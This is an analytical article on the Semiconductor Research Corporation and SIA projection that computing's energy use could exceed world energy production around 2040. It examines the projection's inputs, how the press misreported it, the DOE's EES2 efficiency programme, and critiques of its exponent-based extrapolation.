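# The Semiconductor Research Corporation's Decadal Plan and its projection of computing energy use

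## What the projection says and who made it

The Decadal Plan for Semiconductors is a research agenda for the 2020s from two American chip-industry bodies, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). In it, they warned that by about 2040 computing could need more energy than the whole world produces, unless chips became radically more efficient. They published an interim version in October 2020 and the full plan in January 2021. The 2040 date goes back to a report they issued together in 2015, and it had already made headlines in 2016.

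SRC is a non-profit research consortium that the chip industry set up in 1982. Companies and government agencies pay into a common pool and steer how SRC spends it. University researchers do the work, and the members get the technology, rights to the intellectual property and a supply of graduates to hire. By December 2020 SRC had put more than $2.2 billion into research, according to slides for a webinar on the plan (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, 2020). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), founded in 1977, is the industry's trade association, and its role is roughly to lobby Congress for more research funding. By its own count, in written answers to a later webinar (*Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, 2021), its members accounted for 98 percent of the US semiconductor industry by revenue.

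The committee behind the plan had members from Intel, IBM, Micron, AMD and Amazon, from the non-American firms Samsung, SK hynix, TSMC and MediaTek, and from three US national laboratories. It drew on five workshops, with support from the US Department of Energy. Sandia National Laboratories hosted the computing workshop in October 2019, and researchers from Princeton, Purdue and several other universities took part.

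### Energy, bits and instructions

The projection uses world energy production as the limit on computing's energy use. This is all the energy the world obtains in a year, including oil for engines, gas for heating houses and the energy used to generate electricity. It is several times larger than world electricity generation, so confusing the two changes the date when computing would reach the limit. If computing's energy use doubles every three years, it will reach a limit a quarter as high six years sooner.

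SRC's chief scientist, Victor Zhirnov (2021), estimated that the world's computing used about 10^18 joules of energy in 2018. Electricity statistics usually use terawatt-hours, each equal to 3.6×10^15 joules, so his estimate is roughly 300 terawatt-hours. It appears in *New compute trajectories for energy efficiency*, the slides for an April 2021 webinar.

SRC calculates the energy that chips use by counting bit transitions. A bit transition is one switch of a tiny element in a processor between 0 and 1, and the energy per bit is the energy one transition uses. Zhirnov gave a figure of 10^35 transitions for 2018, which at ten attojoules (10^-17 joules) each gives the 10^18 joules above.

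The energy attributed to a transition depends on how much of the system is counted. The *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, from the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the Semiconductor Industry Association, gives ten attojoules (10^-17 joules) for the processor chip alone. *Rebooting the IT Revolution*, which the same two organizations published five years earlier, in 2015, used 10^-14 joules, a thousand times more, for a whole system with its memory, interfaces and input and output circuits.

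Users care about instructions, the elementary steps of a program, and each instruction takes many bit transitions. Engineers have long measured a processor's speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. For the capacity of all the world's computers, the Decadal Plan uses ZIPS, a billion trillion (10^21) instructions per second. One ZIPS equals 10^15 MIPS. SRC calls the relation between bit transitions and instructions the compute trajectory. In its fit to past processors, transitions rise faster than instructions, so a faster chip uses more bit transitions per instruction.

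The Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, is about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. The chip-level figure of ten attojoules per transition is about 3,000 times that, so reducing the energy per transition could provide a gain of about 3,000-fold at most. The Decadal Plan's goal is a gain of more than a million-fold. The remaining factor of several hundred would have to come from using fewer transitions per instruction, which is why SRC and SIA made a new compute trajectory central to the goal.

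### From a 2015 appendix to a 2021 slide

The 2015 report came out of a two-day workshop in Washington and is mostly about networked sensors, large data sets and security. The energy claim is in an appendix titled "Data Explosion Facts". SIA and SRC used a benchmark of 10^-14 joules per bit for mainstream systems and concluded that, at that level, "computing will not be sustainable by 2040" because it would need more energy than the world was estimated to produce.

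The same appendix projects two other shortages. Storing the world's data in flash memory in 2040 would take about 2.4 billion kilograms of silicon wafers, a hundred times the projected supply, and transmitting all that data would take at least twenty years. Like the energy projection, both extend an exponential demand curve until it exceeds a slower-growing supply. Alongside them, the energy date reads more like one of several ways of dramatising the growth of data than a finding about power systems.

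The trade press covered the claim first. In March 2016, Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* reported it accurately and included an SRC vice-president's description of the chart as a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation. Wider coverage in July contained two errors. It followed the release of the last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared long-range plan for making transistors smaller.

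Press accounts differed on the source of the projection. Power Magazine's *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040* credited the roadmap, although the sentences on energy that it quoted appear in the 2015 report. The Register did the same, in a passage that DSHR's Blog quoted in *End of Moore's Law* (2016). Shepard (2016), in *Running out of Power for Data Centers*, presented the roadmap as SIA's confirmation of an earlier projection. ScienceAlert correctly traced the claim to the 2015 report and said the roadmap had only revived interest in it.

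The other error was about energy, and ScienceAlert made it too. It wrote in its opening sentence that computer chips would need more *electricity* than global energy production could deliver. The Register went further with "more electricity than the world can produce", which replaces the world's energy production with its electricity production, a limit several times lower. In a caption, Power Magazine wrote of the world's "generating capacity", which means the maximum output of power stations at any moment, but SIA and SRC had compared totals of energy over a year. Computing would need far less growth to pass the world's electricity output than to pass its energy production, so a reader who knows the projection only from The Register's wording knows a weaker claim than the one SIA and SRC made.

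SRC and SIA made the claim again, more carefully, in the interim report of October 2020. They wrote that the energy use of general-purpose computing was doubling about every three years, while world energy production was growing by about 2% a year. (They called the growth in production linear, though a steady 2% compounds and doubles production in 35 years.) In their text on the subject, they gave no year when computing would use as much energy as the world produces. They expected that unless efficiency improved radically, "market dynamics" would stop the growth of computing capacity and energy use would level off. They did not predict blackouts. The harm in this outcome, the plan's market-limited scenario, is that the world gets less computing than it wants.

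The full plan followed on 25 January 2021. The 2040 date reappeared in April, when Zhirnov told a webinar audience that computing growth "may be not sustainable by 2040" because its energy requirements would exceed the world's estimated energy production. He credited the statement to the Decadal Plan. The wording was softer than in 2015, when the statement said "will not" and referred to computing itself rather than its growth.

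| Document | What it has on computing's energy use | Year given |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 report | Needs *will* exceed world energy production, at 10^-14 joules per bit | 2040 |
| Interim report, October 2020 | Doubles about every 3 years, against 2% annual growth in world production | None in the text |
| Webinar slides, April 2021 | Growth *may* be unsustainable, as needs would exceed world production | 2040 |

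The figures behind the projection changed much more than its wording. On the chart in his slides, Zhirnov labelled 10^-16 joules per bit as the current value, a hundredth of the 2015 benchmark. With everything else equal, a cut of that size would delay the crossing by about two decades at a three-year doubling time. The date stayed the same, so the estimated number of bit transitions must have risen. The US Energy Information Administration projected world energy production of about 8.6×10^20 joules in 2040, as Power Magazine reported it. At 10^-14 joules each, a little under 10^35 bit transitions a year would use that up. The 2015 report projected that the world would reach that number by 2040, but by Zhirnov's count it had already done so in 2018, more than twenty years earlier.

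The interim report's growth rate also leaves the date somewhat uncertain. If computing used 10^18 joules in 2018, as Zhirnov estimated, and its energy use doubled every three years, it would reach about 1.6×10^20 joules in 2040, a fifth of the projected world total, and would match that total in the late 2040s. If the same number of transitions took 10^-16 joules each, ten times as much energy per bit, computing would match the total about ten years earlier, around 2037. "About 2040" is therefore a fair rounding of what SRC published, provided that nobody relies on the exact year.

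SRC later produced a roadmap for chip packaging and three-dimensional chips. In *Sustainability key to semiconductor roadmap for the chiplet era*, Clarke describes it as an adjunct to the Decadal Plan.

### The request for funding

The Decadal Plan uses the term "seismic shifts" for five trends that today's chip technology cannot accommodate, the last of which is energy. It sets a goal and a sum of money for each.

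| Seismic shift | Goal | Added federal money per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analog hardware, for sensing the physical world | Reduce raw sensor data by 100,000 to 1 | $600 million |
| 2. Memory and storage | More than 100 times today's storage density | $750 million |
| 3. Communication | Move 100 to 1,000 zettabytes (10^21 bytes) a year | $700 million |
| 4. Security | Keep pace with new threats and uses; no numerical target | $600 million |
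| 5. Energy use of computing | More than a million-fold better energy efficiency | $750 million |

The total is $3.4 billion a year for the decade, on top of existing spending, which SRC and SIA described as a tripling of federal funding for semiconductor research. The committee divided the money according to market trends and its own view of what research in each field required. The $750 million for computing is therefore not an estimate of the cost of averting an energy shortage, and it would have been much the same if the crossing had been projected for 2050. The Decadal Plan mentions the alternative of producing more energy only to say that a new compute trajectory would be much more cost-effective, and it doesn't estimate the cost of either.

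The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) openly describes the plan as a call for a larger federal commitment to semiconductors. Asked which new technologies posed the greatest risk to the industry, the webinar's organisers answered that the greatest risk was failing to invest in the research under discussion. The December 2020 slides list a first round of government funding among the plan's next steps. The 2015 report had ended with a similar appeal for a national research initiative on computing.

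SRC's member companies would benefit from publicly funded research into better chips, and SRC already ran university programmes jointly with federal agencies, so it could well have handled some of any new money. The academics and national laboratories at the workshops also depend partly on federal research budgets. All of them stood to gain from a striking number and had little reason to look for a less striking one. That is a good reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Chip designers are also best placed to notice when efficiency gains are slowing, and those at the Sandia workshop had a technical concern that didn't depend on an energy crisis. The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2019), a summary of their meeting, suggested that a machine a thousand times faster than an exascale computer (one that performs 10^18 operations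 per second) might be the first such milestone the industry could not reach with current technology.

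## The case for the warning: how SRC calculated it and who adopted it

SRC projected computing's energy use by extrapolating past growth in the world's computing capacity, converting that capacity from instructions to bit transitions, and multiplying by the energy per bit. It then compared the total with world energy production.

### From instructions to joules

The capacity figures come from Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, who estimated in a 2011 paper in *Science* how much information the world could store, communicate and compute. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Semiconductor Research Corporation extended their trend to 2040 and arrived at about 5×10^23 MIPS. General-purpose computing, the work of ordinary processors (CPUs), made up one part in ten thousand of that, or 5×10^19 MIPS. The rest was special-purpose computing, which includes graphics processors (GPUs) and the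 small controllers inside other machines.

The conversion to bit transitions relies on an empirical law. A chip's transitions per second are its number of transistors, times its clock frequency, times the share of transistors that switch in each cycle. SRC plotted this quantity against speed for processors going back to 1971 and found that the points lay close to a single curve:

instructions per second = 0.1 × (bit transitions per second)^0.64

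Equivalently, transitions rise as speed to the power 1.56. Doubling a chip's speed therefore multiplies its transitions by 2^1.56, or about 2.95, so each instruction takes nearly 50% more transitions than before. To keep the chip's power constant, the energy per transition would have to fall by about two-thirds.

The curve fits the data closely, explaining 98 percent of the variation in the December 2020 slides from the Semiconductor Industry Association and 96 percent in a later version that runs to 2019. SRC usually rounds the exponent up to two-thirds. It has no accepted theory of why the exponent has that value, as it acknowledges in the interim report. After the April 2021 webinar, in written answers from the Semiconductor Industry Association, SRC suggested Rent's rule as one possible explanation. Rent's rule is the observation that, in well-designed circuits, the number of outside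 connections a block needs grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of components in it. If this explanation is right, the limit comes from the wiring, and faster transistors won't remove it.

The energy calculation multiplies the number of transitions by the energy each one uses, and it gives sensible answers for a single chip. By the law, a processor that executes 10^11 instructions per second (100,000 MIPS) makes about 5.6×10^18 transitions per second. At the Decadal Plan's ten attojoules per transition, it would draw 56 watts, and a processor twice as fast would draw about 166 watts. Slides from the Semiconductor Industry Association's April 2021 webinar show processors drawing 100 to 200 watts at about 1,000 MIPS per watt, which is the same range of speed and power.

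Extending the estimate from one chip to the world also requires assuming how the world's instructions are divided among fast and slow chips. The 2015 report gives no figure for this division.

### The inputs in 2015 and 2020

| Input | 2015 report | Decadal Plan and its slides |
|---|---|---|
| Processors behind the law | 39 chips from ten companies, 1971–2011 | Processors from 1971 to 2019 |
| Special-purpose chips | Total doubled to allow for them | Left out |
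| Energy per bit | 10^-14 J, whole system | About 10^-17 J, chip alone |
| World's bit transitions per year | Just under 10^35 around 2040, as the date implies | 10^35 in 2018 |
| Energy used | All the world produces, around 2040 | 10^18 J in 2018, doubling about every 3 years |

SIA and SRC had found no relation between instructions and transitions for special-purpose chips, so as a stopgap they doubled the general-purpose total to "at least partially account" for those chips. They projected that special-purpose chips would supply nearly all the world's instructions.

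The 2015 inputs also fail the single-chip test. The energy per bit transition is far too high. At 10^-14 joules, the 56-watt processor and the system around it would draw 56 kilowatts. The number of transitions, however, looks far too low. If 5×10^19 MIPS of processors ran for a whole year, they would execute about 1.6×10^33 instructions. For their energy use to reach world production only around 2040, those instructions could take just under 10^35 transitions, or fewer than 60 each. By the law, even a one-MIPS chip uses tens of thousands per instruction, and a modern one uses tens of millions. The two errors partly cancelled, so the 2040 date in the 2015 report deserves very little weight. The case for the warning rests on the Decadal Plan's figures for 2018, which are much better.

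SRC checked its newer curve against eight outside estimates, from Ghent University, the International Energy Agency, the European Commission, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Ericsson with the telecoms operator Telia, Huawei, McMaster University and a team led from Northwestern University. SRC's curve covers general-purpose computing, whereas some of the estimates covered all information and communication technology, including networks, and others only servers or datacenters. On a logarithmic chart, such a comparison can reveal a hundredfold error but not a threefold one. It does show that the curve starts from a realistic level, which the 2015 benchmark would not have done.

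### Three scenarios and a million-fold gain

The Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association charted three scenarios for energy use in the interim report. On the current trajectory, the energy per transition keeps falling, but the relationship between transitions and instructions stays the same and energy use keeps rising exponentially. In the market-limited scenario, computing capacity and energy use both level off. On a radically new trajectory, computers get far more instructions out of each transition, so capacity can grow for decades more within the available energy.

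The million-fold gain comes from the new trajectory. SRC and SIA wrote that raising the exponent by only about 30 percent would improve efficiency that much. Small changes in the exponent have such a large effect because it acts on very large numbers. The earlier chip, which runs 10^11 instructions per second, needs 5.6×10^18 transitions per second with an exponent of 0.64 and about 2.6×10^14 with 0.83, a gain of roughly 21,000-fold. The gain grows with speed and passes a million-fold at about 4×10^15 instructions per second, which is in the range of very large machines. With an exponent of 1, which Zhirnov set as the aim, transitions would rise in proportion to instructions, and even the 10^11 chip would gain more than five-million-fold.

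All of this assumes that the other constant in the formula, 0.1, stays the same. Zhirnov's evidence that a better trajectory exists is the human brain, for which that constant is different. He combined two published estimates for the brain: 10^14 instructions per second, based on its image processing, and 10^19 bit transitions per second, based on its control of language, movement and organs. A processor following SRC's law would need about 27,000 times as many transitions to match that speed. The curve he drew for the brain has an exponent of 0.91, more than 40 percent higher than in SRC's law, but its constant is 200 times lower, which offsets much of the gain. Both estimates are also very rough. They make it plausible that something much better than a CPU is possible, but are little help in working out how to build it.

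The engineers at the April webinar offered partial solutions. On a chip made with 5-nanometre technology, transistors cover about 70 percent of the surface but take up only 1.4 percent of the processed volume, so there is room to stack them. The engineers expected stacking to bring at least a tenfold energy saving. They also considered computing inside memory one of the most promising options, but years of work on it had brought no breakthrough in efficiency because moving data still takes so much energy.

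The slides also acknowledged that part of the change was already under way, and that the shift to GPUs and other specialised chips moves the energy limit further into the future. GPUs use less energy than CPUs for the same performance. A CPU spends much of its energy ordering instructions and guessing ahead to find work it can do in parallel, whereas a GPU runs programs whose parallel parts the programmer has already marked.

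### Why something has to give

SRC's argument is strongest without the projected date. Demand for computing has grown exponentially for decades, far faster than world energy production. Engineers have kept computing's energy use below that production by reducing the energy used by each bit transition, but further reductions are getting harder and cannot continue past the Landauer limit. So either the growth of computing will slow sharply or computers will have to work in a different way.

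This reasoning holds even if the inputs contain large errors. If SRC overestimated computing's present energy use by a factor of ten, actual use would still reach SRC's figure in ten years if it doubled every three years. Building more power stations doesn't help for long either, since doubling world energy production would delay the shortage by only three years.

Better transistors alone could not sustain the projected growth in computing either. The interim report projects nearly 10^44 bit transitions for 2050. Even at the Landauer limit, these would take about 3×10^23 joules, some 350 times the world energy production projected for 2040. If transitions grew this much, the three-year doubling time for energy use also couldn't last until 2050. Transitions would grow a billion-fold from 2018 and energy use only about 1,600-fold, which would put the energy per transition far below the Landauer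 limit.

The premise that chip progress is slowing has held up well since 2020. In *What's next for computing?*, Jonathan Koomey (2026) presented counts of transistors per CPU from 1975 to 2025, from a new database that his firm built with colleagues at MIT. In these counts, growth falls behind Moore's law, the trend of doubling about every two years. Koomey, an energy analyst who worked on one of the eight estimates on SRC's chart, still sees room for improvement through better software and system design and smaller switches.

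The argument gives SRC's warning limited support. Any exponential process that uses a resource must slow down at some point, but a forecaster can't tell from this whether computing will slow down in 2030 or 2060, or whether the slowdown will do much harm. The argument does give a good reason to start research early, because new kinds of chip take decades to reach the market.

### The Department of Energy's efficiency programme

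The US Department of Energy used SRC's curve to justify a research programme called Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), which aims to double the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years. Ten doublings over twenty years would multiply efficiency by 1,024, so the headline target is a 1,000-fold gain. The department announced the goal in January 2022 and launched the programme that September.

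Tina Kaarsberg, who leads EES2, and Sadasivan Shankar of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory led the writing of its draft roadmap, *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (2024). The roadmap opens with a chart of SRC's projection that also shows two paths for EES2. In one, growth in computing's energy use slows until it parallels growth in world energy consumption. In the more optimistic one, computing's energy use returns to its mid-2010s level.

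Their target is based on past gains in chip efficiency. Until about 2005, as transistors shrank, the power each one used fell in proportion to its area, a pattern called Dennard scaling. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore used no more power than before, and efficiency doubled every two years. Then voltages fell so low that heat could switch transistors by accident, current began to leak, and the automatic gains ended. Kaarsberg and Shankar named this as one cause of the exponential growth in computing's electricity use that became noticeable by 2010. They also wrote that computing and communications still used only a few percent of electricity, and that the danger was how quickly a small share can grow.

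Doubling every three years for twenty years, as SRC projects, multiplies energy use by about 100. The 1,000-fold gain that EES2 targets would more than offset that growth if all of it were additional to the improvement in devices that SRC's curve already includes, but some of it overlaps. The target is also a thousandth of SRC's million-fold goal, and it doesn't depend on finding a new exponent. In the near term, the roadmap relies on cutting the energy per instruction, which varies by a factor of a million between the most and least demanding types. Much of the work of running an AI model, for example, can use low-precision arithmetic, which takes less energy. Improvements in devices and in software designed together with hardware come later.

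Kaarsberg and Shankar treated SRC's curve as uncertain. They hoped their benchmarks would inspire engineers to "possibly prove wrong dire predictions" about computing's energy use, and they wrote that the roadmap was not a forecast.

EES2 is also not an independent check on SRC. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, SRC was among the first organisations to sign the EES2 pledge, along with Intel, Microsoft, Micron and AMD. SRC's chief scientist, Zhirnov, presented the compute trajectory at the programme's technical workshop that month. In his talk, *From Decadal Plan to actionable all-industry Roadmap* (2022), he asked what could push the exponent from two-thirds towards 1, and whether AI, brain-inspired chips or quantum computers would do it. He is also named as a contributor in the draft roadmap. The department adopted SRC's estimate of demand and added a plan for meeting it.

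EES2 also brought the projection into the debate about AI and datacenters. In *Increasing Computing Energy Efficiency is Key Requirement for Sustainability*, Kaarsberg (2024) presented the SRC curve after a slide of that spring's headlines about AI's demand for power. She listed the growing complexity of AI models as a cause of rising energy use, along with the end of Dennard scaling and the energy needed to move data to and from memory. The 2015 report had hardly considered AI as a source of demand. By 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) was presenting "burgeoning datacenters", used for AI among other things, as a main reason for the programme.

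The programme's membership has grown, but its roadmap has been delayed. Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues counted 65 signatories by April 2024, and SLAC (2026) expected more than 100 by September 2026. The department originally planned to finish the roadmap by the end of 2023. It issued a draft for comment in August 2024 and then planned to publish in 2025. SLAC later scheduled the public release for an anniversary event on 22 September 2026, together with the launch of an EES2 Alliance. Under the two-year doubling schedule, chips were due to be four times as efficient by that date as in 2022. AMD has a faster target, a 100-fold gain by 2027.

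### A physicist and a low-carbon campaign

In *The need for energy-efficient computing*, a post on his physics blog, Douglas Natelson (2022) wrote that SRC's chart had convinced him that the need for efficient hardware was "genuinely pressing", though he acknowledged the dangers of extrapolation. Like SRC, but without giving a date, he concluded that the growth of computing power will slow dramatically, people will find a much more efficient way to compute, or something in between will happen. He gave this as a reason for studying the physics of electronic materials.

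One reader replied that the answer was abundant nuclear power. Natelson agreed that the world needed more of it, but said the problem would remain unless someone built a new two-gigawatt plant every few days. SRC's projection implies roughly that rate for the early 2030s. By 2033, computing would be using 3.2×10^19 joules a year and adding over 200 gigawatts of average demand annually, equivalent to the output of one such plant every three days. In 2021, the projected growth would have required only seven or eight plants a year. Another reader objected that if computing became more efficient, people would simply do more of it, and Natelson accepted this. The objection doesn't undermine SRC's case, since SRC wants the world to have more computing, but it is a problem for anyone who wants efficiency to reduce energy use.

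The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* starts from the same SRC reports but proposes a different remedy. It treats the market-limited scenario as the realistic one, in which rising prices hold back demand before computing uses more energy than the world produces. It argues that the damage will come earlier, from carbon emissions. The university estimates that in 2040 running the world's computing devices would emit 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and making them would emit another 5 billion. The whole world could emit only 13 billion tonnes that year if warming is to stay below 1.5°C. The proposed remedy is "frugal computing", which means treating computation as scarce and keeping devices for much longer.

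The emissions figure of 5 billion tonnes looks too high on the university's own numbers. The university puts current emissions from electricity at about 10 billion tonnes and computing's share of electricity in 2040 at about 30 percent, which would give 3 billion tonnes. The case for longer-lived devices also depends on the device. Manufacture, distribution and disposal account for 72 percent of a mobile phone's climate impact and 52 percent of a laptop's, but manufacture accounts for only about 20 percent of a datacenter server's. Using a phone for many more years would avoid most of its emissions, but a server's electricity use matters more than its manufacture.

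Those who took up the projection did not agree on what it was.

| Who | Computing's projected share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Natelson | About 10% of world energy, or 40% of electricity | Early 2030s |
| University of Glasgow | About 30% of electricity | 2040 |
| Kaarsberg | Nearly 25% of world energy | No date |

If Zhirnov's figure for 2018 doubles every three years, computing would use about 4 percent of the world's energy in 2033 and 20 percent in 2040. Natelson's share for the early 2030s is more than twice that 4 percent. Glasgow's share for 2040 is less than half of that 20 percent, if electricity is a quarter of world energy, as Natelson's two figures imply. The starting points differ even more. The university credits SIA with an estimate that computing already used a little under 10 percent of the world's electricity, whereas Zhirnov's 10^18 joules would be about 1 percent.

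## The case against reading it as a forecast

Chris Rowen, then a chief technology officer at the chip-design company Cadence, raised the main objection in March 2016, six months after the 2015 report. He told Semiconductor Engineering that SRC's exponent of 1.56 applies to making one processor faster, but that much of the world's extra computing will come from using more processors. Energy use should then grow roughly in proportion to computing. With an exponent of 1.0, he said, the crisis would be "decades further out into the future".

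By SRC's law, a chip made 1,000 times faster needs 1,000^1.56, or about 48,000, times as many bit transitions, but a thousand chips of the original speed execute as many instructions with only 1,000 times the transitions. Rowen accepted the law for single chips but objected that SIA and SRC had extended it decades into the future, where the result depends heavily on the exponent.

### What the chip data show

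The law comes from SRC's own scientists. In a 2014 book chapter, *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni fitted it to 39 processors and listed the speed, clock frequency, transistor count and power of 26 processors from 1994 to 2011. Multiplying transistor count by clock frequency gives each chip's transitions per second, so Rowen's point can be tested on pairs of chips from the same year and manufacturing generation.

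| Slower and faster chip | Speed rises | Transitions rise | Rise expected from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA C7, AMD Athlon FX-57 (2005) | 6.7-fold | 9.8-fold | 19-fold |
| Intel Core 2 Extreme with two cores, with four (2006) | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Intel Atom N270, Core i7 920 (2008) | 21-fold | 26-fold | 120-fold |
| AMD E-350, FX-8150 (2011) | 11-fold | 12-fold | 42-fold |

In every pair the transitions rise much less than they would under the law, and in the last three they rise nearly in proportion to speed. The 2006 pair is the closest to Rowen's case, since the faster chip simply has more cores. Power rose 1.7-fold in that pair, slightly less than speed.

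The steep exponent comes from comparing chips of different generations. Between Intel's 1994 Pentium and AMD's 2011 FX-8150, speed rose 580-fold and transitions 23,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 1.58. Each instruction took 40 times as many transitions on the newer chip but only about a forty-seventh of the energy, because the energy per transition had fallen nearly 1,900-fold.

Rowen was right about adding chips, but SRC's law reflects the real effect that transitions grow faster than computing when faster chips replace old ones. In practice, computing grows in both ways. If it grows 1,000-fold because chips become ten times faster and there are a hundred times as many of them, transitions grow about 3,600-fold, which is far closer to Rowen's 1,000 than to SRC's 48,000.

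SRC's own scientists added up the cores when they estimated a whole machine. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had about 3,000 processor cores. Zhirnov and colleagues multiplied one core's transitions by 3,000 and got about 10^22 per second. Watson drew about 200 kilowatts, which works out to about 20 attojoules per transition, close to the Decadal Plan's ten. If they had treated Watson as one very fast processor, the law would have given about 90 times as many transitions, and at the same energy per transition Watson would have drawn 18 megawatts.

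### The missing step from chips to the world

In the 2015 report, SIA and SRC did not explain how they applied a law for single chips to all the world's computers. Neither of the two obvious methods reproduces their chart.

One way to apply the formula is to treat the world as a single giant processor. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Semiconductor Research Corporation gave the formula as 3×10^10 transitions per second, times the speed in MIPS to the power 1.56. For the 5×10^19 MIPS of general-purpose computing that they projected for 2040, it gives 1.6×10^41 transitions per second. Allowing for special-purpose chips doubles that number. At 10^-14 joules per transition, the total would be about 10^35 joules in a year, eight times the energy the Sun gives off in the same time. A crossing in 2040 implies just under 10^35 transitions in the year, or about 3×10^27 per second, so this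 method overshoots by a factor of about 10^14.

The other way is to divide the instructions equally among many identical chips and apply the law to each. To match the chart, each chip would have to run about four instructions per second. The first microprocessors, in 1971, ran tens of thousands per second. Even chips that were idle 99 percent of the time would have to be slower than those.

Either SRC used some other method or it made a mistake. The interim report and the webinar slides include the formula and the world totals but not the step between them, so they don't show which.

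### Specialised chips

Rowen also argued that GPUs and other special-purpose chips are often 10 times, and sometimes 100 times, more efficient than general-purpose processors. SIA and SRC accounted for such chips by doubling the general-purpose total, which he thought understated this benefit.

The 2015 report's figures suggest that special-purpose chips would bring the crossing forward. SIA and SRC expected these chips to execute about 10,000 times as many instructions as general-purpose ones. If each instruction took a hundredth of the energy of a general-purpose one, special-purpose chips would use 100 times as much energy as general-purpose chips. SIA and SRC only doubled the total to account for them, which assumes that both kinds of chip use the same amount. Efficient chips delay the crossing if they take over work that CPUs would otherwise have done, but not if they mostly do additional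 work.

SRC has conceded much of Rowen's point. After the April 2021 webinar, someone asked whether the exponent would improve for processors designed for a particular kind of work. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied in writing that it would, saying that the trajectory changes when GPUs replace CPUs and that chips built for a narrower class of algorithms can change it further. According to another answer, specialised AI designs could eventually improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. Four months earlier, the Association had described computing as already moving rapidly from general-purpose processors to GPUs and other accelerators. SRC was therefore projecting the world's computing energy use from a kind of chip that it expected to do a shrinking share of the work.

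None of these answers makes clear whether GPUs change the exponent or only reduce the energy used at a given speed. Even a one-time hundredfold saving delays the crossing by just twenty years, whereas a lower exponent slows the growth. Rowen was careful not to claim that specialised chips would change the exponent, and SRC didn't know. A panel slide from the Semiconductor Industry Association webinar in December 2020 included the question "Why are we stuck at p=2/3?" and another about whether a new class of AI could help. Zhirnov was still asking about AI in 2022.

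SRC has no settled theory of the exponent. Semiconductor Industry Association slides from April 2021 describe the theory of computer performance as much less solid than the theory of communication, which sets firm limits. They list Rent's rule, the number of switches that each switch has to drive, the flat layout of chips and the use of binary data as possible causes. Without knowing the cause, nobody can say whether the exponent should hold for a new kind of chip. The close fit to past CPUs is limited evidence that it will, because speed and transitions both grew exponentially for forty years, and any two such quantities will lie close to a line on a logarithmic chart.

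Counting transitions also misses much of what limits AI hardware. Zhirnov and colleagues found that switching transistors accounted for only 20 to 30 percent of the energy used by the modern microprocessors they examined, and that wires and leakage took a growing share. In the memory systems they compared, reading one bit took 3 to 6×10^-11 joules, millions of times the ten attojoules of a transition inside a processor. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) accordingly includes targets of more than tenfold gains in accelerators' memory bandwidth, the connections between accelerators and the performance of trained AI models. A law about CPU instructions is of little use for estimating how much energy these gains would save.

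### Scarcity

Rowen's last argument was economic. Petrol in America once cost five cents a gallon, and cars went five or ten miles to the gallon. Someone who assumed the whole world would drive like that could have predicted that oil would run out by 2020. Instead, people responded to expensive petrol, and manufacturers built more efficient cars. Rowen said that computing had been almost free, and that people would use it differently once it became scarce.

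Chip designers had plenty of waste to cut. Aveek Sarkar of Ansys, which makes design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that most chip-design teams had no way of catching coding errors that raised power consumption. He suggested tracking power daily or weekly, as teams already did with bugs.

SRC did not dispute the economics. In the same article, SRC vice-president Celia Merzbacher called the chart a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation "meant to make a point" and said it was unrealistic to expect all the world's energy to go to computing. SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association later built the same reasoning into the market-limited scenario.

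The cost of electricity would probably make buyers cut back well before computing used all the world's energy. Zhirnov and colleagues put the electricity used by information technology in the United States at 290 terawatt-hours a year, costing about $30 billion, or roughly ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the energy Zhirnov estimated for the world's computing in 2018 would also cost about $30 billion. If energy use doubled every three years, the bill would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2040. Using all the world's energy would cost about $25 trillion a year, even if the price didn't rise. This counts heavily against the crossing as a forecast, but much less against SRC's warning that the world would get less computing than it wants.

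### How far the date moves

The following calculations use SRC's figures, but SRC did not publish them. If computing's energy use started at Zhirnov's estimate for 2018 and doubled every three years, it would reach only a fifth of the world's energy in 2040 and would not equal the total until the late 2040s. To equal the total in 2040, it would have to double every 27 months.

The choice of energy per bit moves the projected crossing by more than a decade. It comes around 2037 with the 10^-16 joules on Zhirnov's chart, but about 2050 with the 6×10^-18 joules that the same Semiconductor Industry Association slides give for a CPU. Rounding the fitted exponent up from 0.64 to two-thirds, as SRC often does, cuts the transitions of a chip running 10^11 instructions per second by a factor of 5.6, which delays the crossing by more than seven years.

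A reader of Semiconductor Engineering objected that the 2015 chart held world energy production constant at its 2010 level, but growth of 2% a year until 2040 would have delayed the crossing by less than three years.

The exponent that Rowen questioned has by far the largest effect. SRC's totals of 10^35 transitions in 2018 and nearly 10^44 in 2050 imply growth of about 91 percent a year. If the 1.56 law applies to the world's total, instructions grow by about 52 percent a year. For energy use to double only every three years, the energy per transition must fall by about a third each year, about as fast as it fell between 1994 and 2011. The table keeps the growth in instructions and the fall in energy per transition fixed and changes only the exponent.

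| Exponent | Energy use doubles every | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 (SRC) | 3 years | Late 2040s |
| 1.4 | 4 years | Early 2060s |
| 1.2 | 8 to 9 years | About 2120 |
| 1.0 (Rowen) | No growth | Never |

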